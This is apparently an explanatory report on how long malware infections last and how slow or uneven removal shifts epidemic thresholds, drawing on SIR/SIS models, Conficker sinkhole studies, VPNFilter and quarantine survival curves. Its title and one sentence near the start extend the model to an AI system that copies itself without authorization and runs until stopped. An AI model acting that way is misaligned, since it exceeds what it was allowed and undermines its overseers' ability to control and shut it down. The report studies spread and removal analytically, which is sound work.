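# How long malware infections last, and what slow and uneven removal does to epidemic thresholds for malware and self-copying AI

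## Removal times and the constant-rate assumption

Malware is software that runs on a computer without the owner's consent, usually against the owner's interest. Some malware, such as a computer worm, spreads between machines without human help, and since the early 1990s researchers have modeled that spread with equations from the study of infectious disease. The equations depend on how fast an infected machine infects others and how long it continues to do so. The removal time (T) is the time from the start of an infection until someone cleans, patches, shuts down or replaces the machine. Nearly all the models assume that every infection has the same chance per day of ending, whatever machine it is on and however long it has lasted. This assumption determines the shape of the distribution of removal times and affects the condition for whether an infection dies out or persists. The same math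 applies to an AI replicator, an AI system that can set up further running copies of itself without authorization, since each copy runs until something stops it.

### The SIR and SIS models

The simplest models treat machines as identical and assume that any infected machine can infect any susceptible one. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a cleaned machine is immune for good. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it can be reinfected. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, fits both. Serazzi and Zanero point out in *Computer Virus Propagation Models* that it lived only in memory, so a reboot removed it but left the machine open to reinfection, whereas a patch closed the hole. They think SIR is often the better approximation once a patch or an antivirus signature exists.

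Let s be the share of machines that are susceptible and i the share that are infected, also known as the prevalence. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a long review of the field, cover both models with one pair of equations, which in the notation used here are:

di/dt = βsi − γi

ds/dt = −βsi + χi

The transmission rate β is the number of new infections per day that one infected machine causes when every other machine is susceptible. The removal rate γ is the chance per day that an ongoing infection ends. The constant χ equals γ in the SIS model, where cleaned machines become susceptible again, and 0 in the SIR model, where they do not.

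At the start of an outbreak, s is close to 1 and the first equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. The infection grows exponentially if β is larger than γ and fades if it is smaller. The reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the mean number of new infections that one infection causes when every other machine is susceptible, so the persistence threshold is R0 = 1. If an infected machine infects 0.10 others per day and γ is 0.05 per day, R0 is 2 and prevalence at first doubles about every 14 days. If defenders double the removal rate, R0 falls to 1 and growth stops.

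Above the threshold, an SIS infection spreads until so few machines are susceptible that each infected machine infects, on average, only one other before it is cleaned. That happens when βs = γ, so s = 1/R0 and i = 1 − 1/R0. Epidemiologists call this steady level of infection endemic. In *Computer Viruses*, a paper from IBM's virus laboratory, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) simulated 100 machines with transmission five times as fast as removal. The infection climbed and then levelled off; the formula gives a plateau of 80 machines. An SIR infection has no such plateau. It depletes the susceptible machines and dies out unless new ones keep arriving. Forien, Pang and Pardoux (2021), in *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling*, explain that an infection can become endemic only where births, immigration or lost immunity provide new susceptibles. For computers, these are newly connected or reinstalled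 machines.

Malware that persists years after its outbreak may be endemic, with new infections replacing old ones, or it may be left over from old infections that nobody has removed. A count of infected machines alone doesn't show which is the case.

The threshold is also less sharp than the equations suggest. An infection with R0 above 1 can still die out by chance while it is on only a few machines. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009) note in *Virus Spread in Networks* that in an exact SIS model of a finite network, the infection always disappears eventually, because at some point every machine will by chance be clean at once. On large, fully connected networks well above the threshold, this would take longer than a human lifetime.

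### What a constant removal rate implies

The survival function S(t) is the share of infections that last longer than t. If γ is constant, then in each short interval the same fraction of the remaining infections ends, so dS/dt = −γS, and the solution is

S(t) = exp(−γt).

The mean removal time is the area under this curve, 1/γ, so R0 is β times the mean removal time. Half of all infections are gone after ln 2/γ, or about 0.69/γ. With γ at 0.05 per day, the mean is 20 days and the half-life is about 14 days. One infection in ten lasts more than 46 days, and one in a thousand lasts more than 138.

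Under the exponential curve, an infection's age doesn't affect its chance of ending. Among infections that have already lasted t days, the share that lasts another u days is S(t + u)/S(t) = exp(−γu) for any t. With γ at 0.05, an infection that began a year ago has the same 4.9% chance of ending within the next day as one that began this morning. But a machine that has stayed infected through a year of antivirus updates is probably less likely to be cleaned within the next day than a newly infected one.

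The removal rate can vary with an infection's age t if we define it as γ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the fraction of infections that last longer than t. This is the rate at which infections end at age t, among those that last that long. Statisticians call it a hazard function, and *Validity of Markovian modeling for transient memory-dependent epidemic dynamics* (2023) defines one in the same way for the time until a machine or person becomes infected. In the constant-rate model, γ(t) is the same at every age.

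In many human diseases, the recovery rate rises during the illness instead of staying constant. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that the infectious period for these diseases clusters around a well-defined mean, so a patient who has been ill for a long time is more likely than a new one to recover tomorrow. For malware, the removal rate is suspected to fall, so that the longer an infection has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon.

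### Heavy tails and infinite means

If the removal rate falls but levels off above zero, S(t) eventually shrinks exponentially at that final rate. If the rate approaches zero, S(t) eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which is called a heavy tail. The best-known kind is the power law, in which S(t) falls like t^(−α) for large t, where α is the tail exponent.

The table compares an exponential distribution of removal times with a power law that has the same median of 10 days. Under the exponential, 6.9% of the remaining infections are removed per day, whatever their age. Under the power law, the fraction of infections remaining after t days is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/10), which has a tail exponent of 1.

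| Age of infection | Share left, exponential | Share left, power law | Removal rate per day, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 10 days | 50% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 100 days | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 days | about 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0% | 0.1% |

For the first ten days, the two curves stay within five percentage points of each other, with the power law lower because it removes young infections faster. A study that stopped there would have trouble telling them apart. Out of a million infections, about 1,000 remain after 100 days under the exponential and about 91,000 under the power law. After 1,000 days, none remain under the exponential and nearly 10,000 remain under the power law. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the power law approaches a straight line that drops tenfold for each tenfold increase in age, while the exponential bends downwards more and more steeply.

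This power law also has an infinite mean, as power laws do when α is 1 or less. The mean is the area under S(t), which is 46 days up to t = 1,000 days, 69 up to 10,000 and 92 up to 100,000, and each further tenfold extension adds another 23. The area under the exponential levels off at its mean of 14 days. No real machine stays infected forever, so the infinite mean is a property of the formula. In practice, the average removal time depends on how long someone keeps watching, or on whatever eventually cuts off the tail, such as the machine's retirement.

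A published power-law exponent may describe either the survival function or the density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. The density's exponent λ is larger by one than the survival function's exponent α, so α = λ − 1. An exponent of 1.8 therefore means an infinite mean removal time if it is λ and a finite one if it is α. *SIS Epidemic Modelling on Homogeneous Networked System* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which extends the SIS model to arbitrary removal times, uses λ and requires it to be above 2, which excludes infinite means. The paper also covers the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the removal time follows a bell curve. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its mean is always finite.

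### Slow, uneven and heavy-tailed removal

Accounts of long-lived malware often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Removal can be slow without infection times having a heavy tail. If the removal rate γ is a constant 0.001 per day, the half-life is 693 days, and 2.6% of the original infections remain after ten years. A worm that began on ten million machines would still be on 260,000 of them. So the fact that Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, lingered on many machines for years does not prove a heavy tail. Conversely, infection times can have a heavy tail even if their median is an hour.

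Uneven removal, also called heterogeneous removal, means that the removal rate differs between machines or groups of machines. Suppose 80% of infected machines have attentive owners who remove infections at 9.5% per day, while the other 20% are neglected and lose their infections at 0.5% per day. The median is again 10 days. The removal rate across the whole population starts at 7.7% per day. By day 100 it is 0.5%, although no machine's own rate has changed, because all but about one in 2,000 of the remaining infections are on neglected machines. An observer who saw only the totals could easily conclude that infections become harder to remove with age.

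This population does not have a heavy tail. After 100 days, 12% of its infections remain, compared with 9% under the power law in the table. After 1,000 days, 0.13% remain, compared with 1% under the power law. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, almost none remain, compared with 0.1% under the power law. Any finite mix of exponentials eventually decays at the slowest group's rate, because the faster groups disappear first. A population of machines with constant removal rates can have a heavy tail only if it includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

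Heavy-tailed removal describes the far end of the survival function. It can occur even if all machines are alike, for instance if every owner is alert to odd behaviour in the first week and gradually stops noticing. The two-group mix and the power law stay fairly close for the first few months, so data that cover only those months can support the claim that removal is uneven, but not that it is heavy-tailed.

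### Why modellers chose the constant rate

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick founded this kind of modelling with a 1927 paper in which the chance of recovery depended on how long someone had been infected. They treated constant rates as a special case in one section. Forien and colleagues regard the constant-rate equations as a "rather unrealistic approximation" of the full theory, to be used only where both behave alike. They observe that almost all later models nevertheless use the special case, and that people who cite the 1927 paper mostly mean that section.

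The attraction is that the equations need no memory. If n(u) is the rate of new infections at time u, and all the initial infections began at time 0, then the share infected at time t is

i(t) = i(0)S(t) + ∫ n(u)S(t − u) du, with u running from 0 to t.

Each past infection counts in proportion to its chance of having lasted this long, so the modeller must keep the full history of when infections began. If S is exponential, differentiating this expression gives di/dt = n(t) − γi(t), and the modeller needs only the number infected now. *Epidemics with general generation interval distributions* (2009) likewise shows that with constant infectiousness and exponential recovery, the ages of the infections become irrelevant and a general model reduces to the standard SIR equations. It also shows that these equations cannot closely follow an epidemic of a disease whose carriers stop being infectious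 for a while and then start again, even if the modeller matches the average duration of infection. Work that sets out to drop the memoryless assumption can still keep it for recovery. *Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (2025) gives infection times a more general distribution but, in its main case, leaves recovery at a constant rate.

Computer virus models inherited the constant-rate assumption. According to Serazzi and Zanero, the first full application of epidemic mathematics to computer viruses was an SIS model on a network, which Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published in 1991. White and colleagues later wrote that each day there is some probability that someone discovers an infected system, which is then cleaned and becomes uninfected again. They called this the virus's death rate. In 2009 Van Mieghem and colleagues called SIS and SIR the standard models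 for computer viruses, and their own model also gave each infected machine a constant cure rate.

IBM's records include a period when the death rate was not constant. The Michelangelo virus overwrote data on any infected computer started up on 6 March, and in early 1992 alarmed news coverage led people to buy antivirus software. In the two weeks before that date, reports of all kinds of viruses rose sharply, and users found the unrelated Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. White and colleagues attribute the jump to people looking for viruses, and they think the search probably reached systems that would otherwise have stayed infected for a very long time. Neither the age of the infections nor neglect explains this change, because the death rate rose for almost everyone at once in response to a date.

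The first model of Code Red, by Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver, had no removal, so infected machines stayed infected. It matched the worm's early growth well but could not explain why scanning declined in the last hours of 19 July 2001. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, pointed out that more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had already stopped scanning before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. They restored the constant-rate removal term, γI, and added the patching of susceptible machines and a transmission rate that fell as the worm clogged routers. Their curve followed the observed decline closely.

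That fit is weak evidence for a constant rate. Zou and colleagues chose γ and four other parameters to make the curve match the data, and a machine that "went quiet" might have been patched, rebooted or merely cut off by a filter. The outbreak was also over within a day, so it can't show how infections behave once they are months old.

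## Conficker and other botnets counted over many years

Conficker has a much longer record than Code Red. It appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. About a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released at the end of December 2008, also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm was hard to remove because it switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked security websites.

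The infected machines formed a botnet, a group of machines that attackers can control remotely. Each machine tried to contact a new list of 250 domain names every day, and the attackers needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. In early 2009, security companies, domain registries and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group and began to register or block the names before the attackers could use them. They pointed names at sinkholes, servers that defenders run in place of the attackers' server and that log the internet address of every machine that makes contact. The attackers reached part of the botnet again in March 2009 and used it in April to sell fake antivirus software, but they later abandoned it. After that, the number of infected machines depended on how fast the worm spread by itself and how fast people removed it.

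### The Delft study

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole logs to measure how fast different countries got rid of the worm. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, had records of most of the botnet's daily contacts from February 2009 to September 2014. They analysed 62 countries: all members of the OECD and the European Union, plus 21 others with many Conficker or spam-sending machines.

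The logs record internet addresses, and counting addresses overstates the number of machines wherever providers keep changing them. A German household typically gets a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch household may keep the same one for months. The Delft team therefore averaged the number of distinct addresses seen in each hour, since few addresses change within an hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but if it always misses about the same fraction, the yearly percentage decline is still right. The team also divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. Because sinkhole failures had caused sudden false drops, they discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months.

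In nearly every country the count rose quickly, levelled off and then slowly declined. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, almost two years after the last relevant patches came out. At the peak, infections ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to over 1% in others, with a median of 0.1%. The team thinks the worm had by then infected nearly all the machines that were unpatched or lacked security software. They described each curve with a logistic rise, in which growth slows as the worm approaches a limit, followed by an exponential decline:

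bots(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))) before the peak

bots(t) = H exp(−δ(t − t_P)) after the peak

Here r is the growth rate, K the limit, t₀ the midpoint of the rise, H the height of the peak and t_P its date. The paper uses γ for the decay rate of the count, but this report uses δ because γ already stands for the rate at which individual infections end.

In the median country the decay rate δ was 0.009 per week, which means the count fell by 37% a year and halved every 77 weeks. If no new infections occurred during the decline, the average infection lasted about 111 weeks. In the slow countries δ was about 0.005 per week and the count fell by 23% a year, while in the fastest it fell by more than 50% a year. Belarus had the highest decay rate although its peak was well above the median, so a country with many infections did not necessarily remove them slowly.

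The curve fitted closely in all 62 countries, with R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, between 0.95 and 1. The team also tried the SIR model and the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components. Both had a lower adjusted R² in almost every country, and in some countries the estimates were unstable because quite different parameters fitted equally well. The team says its two-part curve did better because it could follow sharp peaks, such as those in Hungary and South Africa, as well as the decline. The comparison therefore covers the whole rise and fall, and doesn't show whether an exponential or a heavy tail fits the decline better. Including a logistic rise followed by a power-law decline would have tested that.

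Asghari and colleagues conclude from the fits that infected machines "get cleaned up at a constant rate". This weakens the common argument that Conficker proves malware infections have a heavy tail. At the median rate, exponential decay alone would leave about 1% of infections in place after ten years.

The straight decline is evidence against at least one kind of heavy tail. Suppose that all the infections began in early 2009, that no new ones followed, and that removal times had a power-law tail with exponent 1. The removal rate for infections t years old would then be about 1/t per year. It would be about 0.5 per year at the end of 2010, close to the median country's 0.47, and about 0.17 by September 2014, when the infections were almost six years old. By then, 35% of the peak would have remained, compared with 17% at a constant rate. On a logarithmic plot, the declines in Russia, Belarus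 and Germany are nearly straight lines, with no slowdown of that size.

The authors do not claim that the assumptions behind the two curves are fully satisfied. They say they chose the curves for simplicity, since nobody knew the exact dynamics. They had rejected standard epidemic models partly because a constant transition rate might hold over a few weeks but not over six years. That objection also applies to their own inference about cleanup.

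### Cleanup campaigns and old computers

Several countries, including Germany, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, had set up national anti-botnet centres, which collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet service providers (ISPs) and offered customers help with cleaning. Asghari and colleagues found no clear difference between these countries and the others in the growth, peak or decline of infections. If removal depended mainly on outside effort, infections should have fallen faster in the countries with centres. The test of the decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about half the time. With so few centres, though, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

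The team looked for reasons why the centres might have failed. The centres worked mainly through ISPs, which could have reached most infections, because 64% to 89% of the infected machines in these countries in 2010 were on retail ISP networks. The German and Dutch centres said they had sent Conficker data to the ISPs, but the ISPs may have ignored it because the botnet was no longer dangerous. Two North American ISPs that did notify their customers told the researchers that some repeatedly ignored the notices, while others cleaned their machines and soon caught the worm again.

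The team also compared Conficker's decline with the replacement of old computers, because discarding an infected computer ends the infection without any cleaning. For each country, they estimated how fast the combined market share of Windows XP and Vista fell between January 2011 and June 2013, and compared this with Conficker's decay rate. The two rates were only weakly correlated (rank correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than XP and Vista did.

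If infected machines were typical XP and Vista machines, their numbers should have fallen faster than those of XP and Vista, because people were cleaning some infected machines as well as replacing others. The authors infer that owners of infected machines were less likely than the average consumer to upgrade. This supports uneven removal, with infections concentrated among owners who do little to maintain their computers. The comparison is rough, however, because market share also falls when people buy additional computers and keep their old ones, and new Conficker infections would slow the worm's decline even if owners did not differ.

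### New infections and the falling count

The number of infected machines changes by new infections minus removals. In the SIR and SIS equations, the infected share i changes at the rate (βs − γ)i, so a falling count has a decay rate of

δ = γ − βs.

A sinkhole count gives the net rate of decline, δ, but not the removal rate, γ. If Conficker infected no new computers after 2010, γ was 0.009 per week and the mean removal time was 111 weeks. But if owners removed 5% of infections each week while new infections added 4.1%, the count would fall by the same 0.9% a week and the mean removal time would be 20 weeks. If the removal rate was constant, 111 weeks is therefore the upper limit for the mean removal time in the median country.

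The shape of the curve doesn't determine how removal times are distributed either. If every infection lasted exactly four weeks, and new infections fell by 37% a year because fewer vulnerable machines were left, the count at any time would equal the last four weeks' new infections, so it would also fall by 37% a year. The decline would be exactly exponential even though no infection lasted longer than four weeks.

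New infections did occur. Besides the ISP customers who caught the worm again, Asghari and colleagues cite Microsoft's report that reinfection was a major problem for some companies. eWeek quoted Mikko Hyppönen of the security firm F-Secure on organisations that put great effort into cleaning a large network, then found it infected again within hours. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) describes how the worm kept reinfecting machines inside company networks long after most of the internet was closed to it. It tried 243 common passwords on shared drives, and a single infected machine kept attacking all the others on its network. If someone cleans a machine on Monday and the worm reinfects it on Tuesday, the two infections look like one long infection in sinkhole data.

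The pace of the decline also gives some reason to think that new infections were fairly few compared with existing ones. The supply of vulnerable machines was shrinking as people replaced XP and Vista. If that supply fell by 37% a year in the example with 5% removal a week, new infections would drop from 4.1% of the count per week to 2.6% after one year, and the count would then be falling by 2.4% a week instead of 0.9%. The decline in the Delft data did not speed up like this. Either new infections were a small part of the total, or most of them happened inside company networks where the supply of vulnerable machines hardly changed, or a growing share of stubborn infections happened to cancel out the acceleration. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the sinkhole logs, so they have to follow individual machines.

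### Adding up countries with different rates

Even if the rate of decline in each country is constant, the worldwide count falls more and more slowly, because the slow countries make up a growing share of the remaining infections. The same happens with a mix of attentive and neglectful owners. For example, suppose two countries start with the same number of infections, and the count falls at a rate of 0.005 per week (23% a year) in one and 0.0133 per week (50% a year) in the other. These rates are about the slow and fast ends of the range in the Delft study, and their average, 0.0092, is close to the study's median.

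| Years after the peak | Left in the slow country | Left in the fast country | Left in both together | Left if both fell at the average rate | Slow country's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 50% | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| 4 | 35% | 6.3% | 21% | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.85% | 99% |

After ten years, the two countries together have more than four times as many infections as the average rate would give, and almost all of them are in the slow country. The combined count falls by 36% in the first year and by 23% in the tenth. From the tenth year on, it declines very nearly exponentially at the slow country's rate.

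The same thing can happen within a country, even when a single exponential fits the country's counts well. The two groups in the table could be groups of owners in one country. A single exponential fitted by least squares to their combined count over the first three and three-quarter years, the length of the decline in the Delft data, would still have an R² above 0.99. This is because the fit gives the most weight to the large counts near the peak, while the two groups differ most in the small counts at the end.

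This happened in the Netherlands. Asghari and colleagues report that retail ISP networks had 72% of Dutch Conficker infections in 2010 and only 37% in 2013. For every 100 infections on other networks, ISP networks had about 257 in 2010 and 59 in 2013. This more than fourfold drop in three years means that the decay rate was about 0.5 per year higher on ISP networks than on other networks, a difference about as large as the median country's overall decay rate of 0.47 per year. Yet the Dutch total fits a single exponential with an R² of at least 0.95. The Netherlands may be an extreme case, since the ISP share moved by at most seven percentage points in the other countries with cleanup centres or similar schemes.

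Infections also seem to have collected on neglected machines. For six weeks at the end of 2014, the Delft team compared the Conficker logs with those from the sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. About 15% of the addresses in the GameoverZeus logs also appeared in the Conficker logs, although each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers. The overlap was 6% when the team compared the logs day by day. Part of the overlap comes from households and offices where several machines share one address, but one would also expect overlap if some owners rarely remove malware.

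### Estimates after 2014

The Delft data ended in September 2014, with an estimate of just under a million infected machines. At a steady decline of 37% a year, about 110,000 would have been left by the middle of 2019. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives a much higher figure for that time, as many as 500,000 unpatched Windows systems. The difference looks like strong evidence that the decline had slowed, though pooling countries with different rates of decline would explain some of the difference. If the million infections of 2014 were what remained of the two-country mix in the table, about 250,000 would have been left in 2019. Even if all of them had been in countries where the count fell by only 23% a year, 290,000 would have been left. A decline from a million to 500,000 is about 14% a year, slower than the slow end of the Delft range.

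But the 500,000 figure is hardly a measurement. Bekker's post, which summarises a New York Times article by Mark Bowden, gives no source or method for it, and "as many as" makes it an upper estimate. The figure refers to computers the worm could control, which may not be the same as infected computers in a sinkhole's logs.

The other estimates also use different methods. Microsoft, in a post about Bowden's 2011 book on the worm, put the number of infected computers at roughly 3.2 million. Press coverage in June 2015 reported about 400,000 infections. A year later Lemos reported, from Conficker Working Group data, that some 600,000 internet addresses were still sending Conficker traffic. The table compares these numbers with a steady 37% annual decline that passes through one million in September 2014.

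| Date | Reported number | What it counts | Steady 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3.2 million | Infected computers (Microsoft) | 4.0 million |
| September 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Infected machines (Asghari and colleagues) | 1 million |
| June 2015 | 400,000 | Infections, from press coverage | 710,000 |
| June 2016 | 600,000 | Internet addresses (Lemos) | 450,000 |
| July 2019 | Up to 500,000 | Unpatched computers, no method given (Bekker) | 110,000 |

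The last three rows are much more likely to measure different things than to show a botnet that grew by half between 2015 and 2016 and then barely shrank in three years. A count of addresses depends heavily on how long the counting lasts. In the last six weeks of 2014, the Conficker sinkhole logged 12 million distinct addresses, more than ten times the number of machines that the Delft team thought were infected. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2012) reported about 25 million victims when other reports gave 7 to 15 million. The Delft team says the paper's results are skewed because it ignored changing addresses. We can't tell whether the 600,000 addresses of 2016 are above or below the projection without knowing whether they were counted over an hour, a day or a month.

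Antivirus companies publish longer series, but these count detections, meaning each time their software found or blocked the worm on a customer's machine. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 2.56 million detections for 2012 and 1.82 million for 2013. Quarterly detections fell from 741,000 in the first quarter of 2013 to 229,000 in the fourth, which the company attributes to people moving to newer versions of Windows. It reports 288,374 and 298,000 infections for 2014 and 2015, but it is unclear whether these are totals for each year or separate totals for large and small companies. Monthly detections stayed above 20,000 in 2016 and 2017, which is at least 240,000 a year.

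If the two figures are yearly totals, Trend Micro's detections fell very quickly until 2014 and then hardly at all for three years. A decline of 37% a year would have reduced them from 288,000 in 2014 to about 72,000 by 2017. Of the later Conficker figures, these come closest to showing a slowing decline, as would happen if a small group of machines kept the infection alive. Trend Micro traced 34% of its detections of the most common variant in 2016, and 41% in 2017, to government, manufacturing and healthcare, where large organisations often cannot easily upgrade old systems.

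Detections are a poor guide to how many machines are infected, though, and a worse guide to how long each infection lasts. One infected machine that keeps attacking its neighbours can set off thousands of alerts on machines that never become infected. The totals also depend on how many customers the security company has and where they are. Trend Micro's *Why is Conficker/DOWNAD still a persistent threat?* gives almost 30,000 infected systems worldwide for the last quarter of 2010. Two years later the company counted 2.56 million detections, but nobody thinks the worm grew eightyfold. Smarter MSP, a vendor's blog, repeats an unsourced estimate of 150,000 detections a month in September 2020, several times Trend Micro's minimum for 2017. F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* reports millions of attempted infections every year, which even a few thousand infected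 machines could produce.

Hong Kong has a more consistent series. The city's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, takes the number of distinct addresses that try to contact each botnet on each day, and publishes the highest daily number in the quarter. In HKCERT's *香港保安觀察報告* (2019), the figures for Conficker are:

| Quarter | Highest daily number of addresses | Change from the previous quarter |
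|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | 838 | |
| Q2 2018 | 752 | −10% |
| Q3 2018 | 651 | −13% |
| Q4 2018 | 595 | −9% |
| Q1 2019 | 565 | −5% |

The count fell by 33% over the year. A fall of 37% would have brought it to 528. So a decade after the worm appeared, its remaining infections in Hong Kong were disappearing nearly as fast as those in the median country of the Delft study had between 2010 and 2014. If the decline had followed a single power law matching the 2010 rate, it would have slowed to about 10% a year by 2018.

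That is better evidence against a strongly slowing decline than the 500,000 figure is for one, because HKCERT counted the same thing each time. But it covers only one city and has only five numbers. The quarterly falls shrank from 13% to 5%, but a shift of 30 addresses in a few hundred can come from chance, or from how many people had their computers on during the busiest day. HKCERT also warns readers not to compare numbers from its different sources directly, because the sources use different methods. It still publishes its *HK Security Watch Report* every quarter, and by February 2026 the reports covered up to the end of 2025. If the later editions kept the same count for Conficker, those seven more years of data would be a much better test for a slowdown.

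### VPNFilter and other botnets

Routers are a second case, and their owners are even less likely to notice an infection. The security company Cisco Talos first reported VPNFilter, malware that infects routers and network storage devices, in May 2018. American authorities, helped by the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security organisation, took over one of the malware's domain names and turned it into a sinkhole, which recorded over 14,000 infected networks in its first two months. More than two years later, Trend Micro and Shadowserver found 5,447 devices contacting the sinkhole on a single day.

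The infections probably fell by less than the 61% these two numbers suggest, which would be about a third a year and close to the rate for Conficker. The two-month total includes devices that connect only now and then, and it counts some devices more than once as their addresses change, while the single day's count does neither. Only 363 of the 5,447 devices connected back when the researchers sent a test signal, although a firewall could have blocked others.

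Routers infected with VPNFilter were hard to clean. Restarting the router removed the malware's later components but left the first one, which could wait for new instructions. Most of these devices do not update themselves, so the owner has to find the new firmware on the maker's website and install it. Many people rent their router from an ISP and don't have the password. A large share of the infections in Trend Micro's data did end, although the company concludes that router infections "are never cleaned" and end only when someone replaces the device. The company suggests that owners may have replaced or updated their routers, or that operators of rival botnets, which compete for the same devices, may have removed VPNFilter to make room for their own malware.

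Not all the other botnets in Hong Kong declined as Conficker did over the same five quarters. WannaCry, a worm that encrypts files for ransom and spreads through a Windows flaw, fell from 1,510 addresses to 989, about as fast as Conficker. Virut went from 311 to 305 and Avalanche from 241 to 236. Virut can spread through USB drives and shared folders, so its flat count may mean that new infections were replacing old ones. Conficker's count was also flat at its 2010 peak, despite a lot of turnover. VPNFilter was at 87 addresses, up 3.6% on the previous quarter. Mirai, which infects cameras and other devices through their factory passwords, nearly doubled to 4,521. These counts don't measure removal times, which may have been long or short in each case.

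Taking down a botnet's controllers does not clean the infected machines. In the autumn of 2024, HKPC's *HKCERT Unveils Q3 Hong Kong Security Watch Report* directed readers to removal instructions for 911 S5, a botnet of nearly 19 million IP addresses that had already been dismantled.

If most leftover infections end when the machine is replaced, replacement limits how heavy the tail can be. Joe Stewart, a member of the original Conficker Working Group, told Lemos in 2016 that many of the remaining infected machines were old, often with pirated Windows and updates turned off, and that their owners had no reason to fix them. "So we just have to wait for hard drive failure," he said. Hard drives and routers become more likely to fail as they age, so the removal rate for machines that nobody cleans should eventually rise instead of approaching zero.

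## Studies that follow individual infected machines

To measure removal times directly, researchers have to watch the same machines from day to day and record when each infection ends. Internet providers can do this better than sinkhole operators because they know which customer is behind an address, so they don't mistake an address change for a cleaned machine. Michel van Eeten, a co-author of the Conficker study, and his colleagues at Delft have published four studies with providers' help.

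### Infections that outlast the study

Every such study ends while some machines are still infected. The researchers know only that these infections lasted at least until the study ended. Statisticians call these observations right-censored.

Suppose a provider follows ten infected machines for 14 days. The owners clean two of them on day 1 and one each on days 2, 4, 7 and 10. One customer moves to another provider on day 5 with the machine still infected, and three machines are still infected on day 14. If the researchers drop the four unfinished infections, the average removal time of the other six is 4.2 days. If they treat the four as ending when last seen, the average is 7.2 days. Both figures are too low. If the three infections still present on day 14 lasted 100 days each, the true average would be at least 33 days.

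The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids this problem by counting each machine only while it is under observation. Each time a removal occurs, the researchers take the machines that were infected and under observation just before it, calculate the fraction that stayed infected, and multiply the running estimate of S(t) by that fraction.

| Day | Infected and under observation | Removed | Fraction remaining | Estimate of S(t) |
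|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.36 |

The customer who left counts only until day 5, so five machines remain under observation on day 7. The curve stops at 0.36 on day 14, so it can't give a mean removal time, only the area under the curve up to that day, which is 7.9 days. If the removal rate is constant, six removals in 72 machine-days of observation give a rate of 0.083 per day and a mean of 12 days. But that estimate assumes that the three remaining infections will end at the same rate as the earlier ones.

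The method also assumes that machines that drop out of the study are as likely to be cleaned up as those that stay in it, which may be wrong if annoyed customers cancel their contracts instead of cleaning up. It also allows only one removal per machine. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), a study of misconfigured websites, notes that the method counts a site as fixed for good once it has been fixed. With malware, researchers must decide whether a machine that disappears from the data for a week and then returns had one long infection or two short ones.

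### Customers in quarantine

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the Delft studies with a published curve. It covers 1,208 home customers whom a European internet provider quarantined between April and October 2017 because their machines appeared in Shadowserver's reports. The quarantine, which the industry calls a walled garden, limited customers to 41 websites, including those for antivirus tools, Windows updates and online banking, and showed them a page about the infection. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form, but only twice in 30 days. After that, they had to get the provider's staff to release them or wait 30 days for the quarantine to expire.

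The team counted a machine as clean if the same infection did not reappear within 30 days of release from quarantine. Among customers who were quarantined more than once, the median gap between quarantines was four days, so most of these repeat quarantines were probably for infections that had never ended. Under the 30-day rule, 13% of these customers count as reinfected, compared with 16% under a 20-day rule and 7% under a 40-day rule.

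The team published a Kaplan–Meier curve with the number of customers still infected at three-day intervals. The last column of the table is calculated from those counts.

| Days since first notification | Still infected | Share | Removal rate per day since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,208 | 100% | |
| 3 | 474 | 39% | 31% |
| 6 | 335 | 28% | 12% |
| 9 | 256 | 21% | 9.0% |
| 12 | 211 | 17% | 6.4% |
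| 15 | 173 | 14% | 6.6% |
| 30 | 89 | 7.4% | 4.4% |

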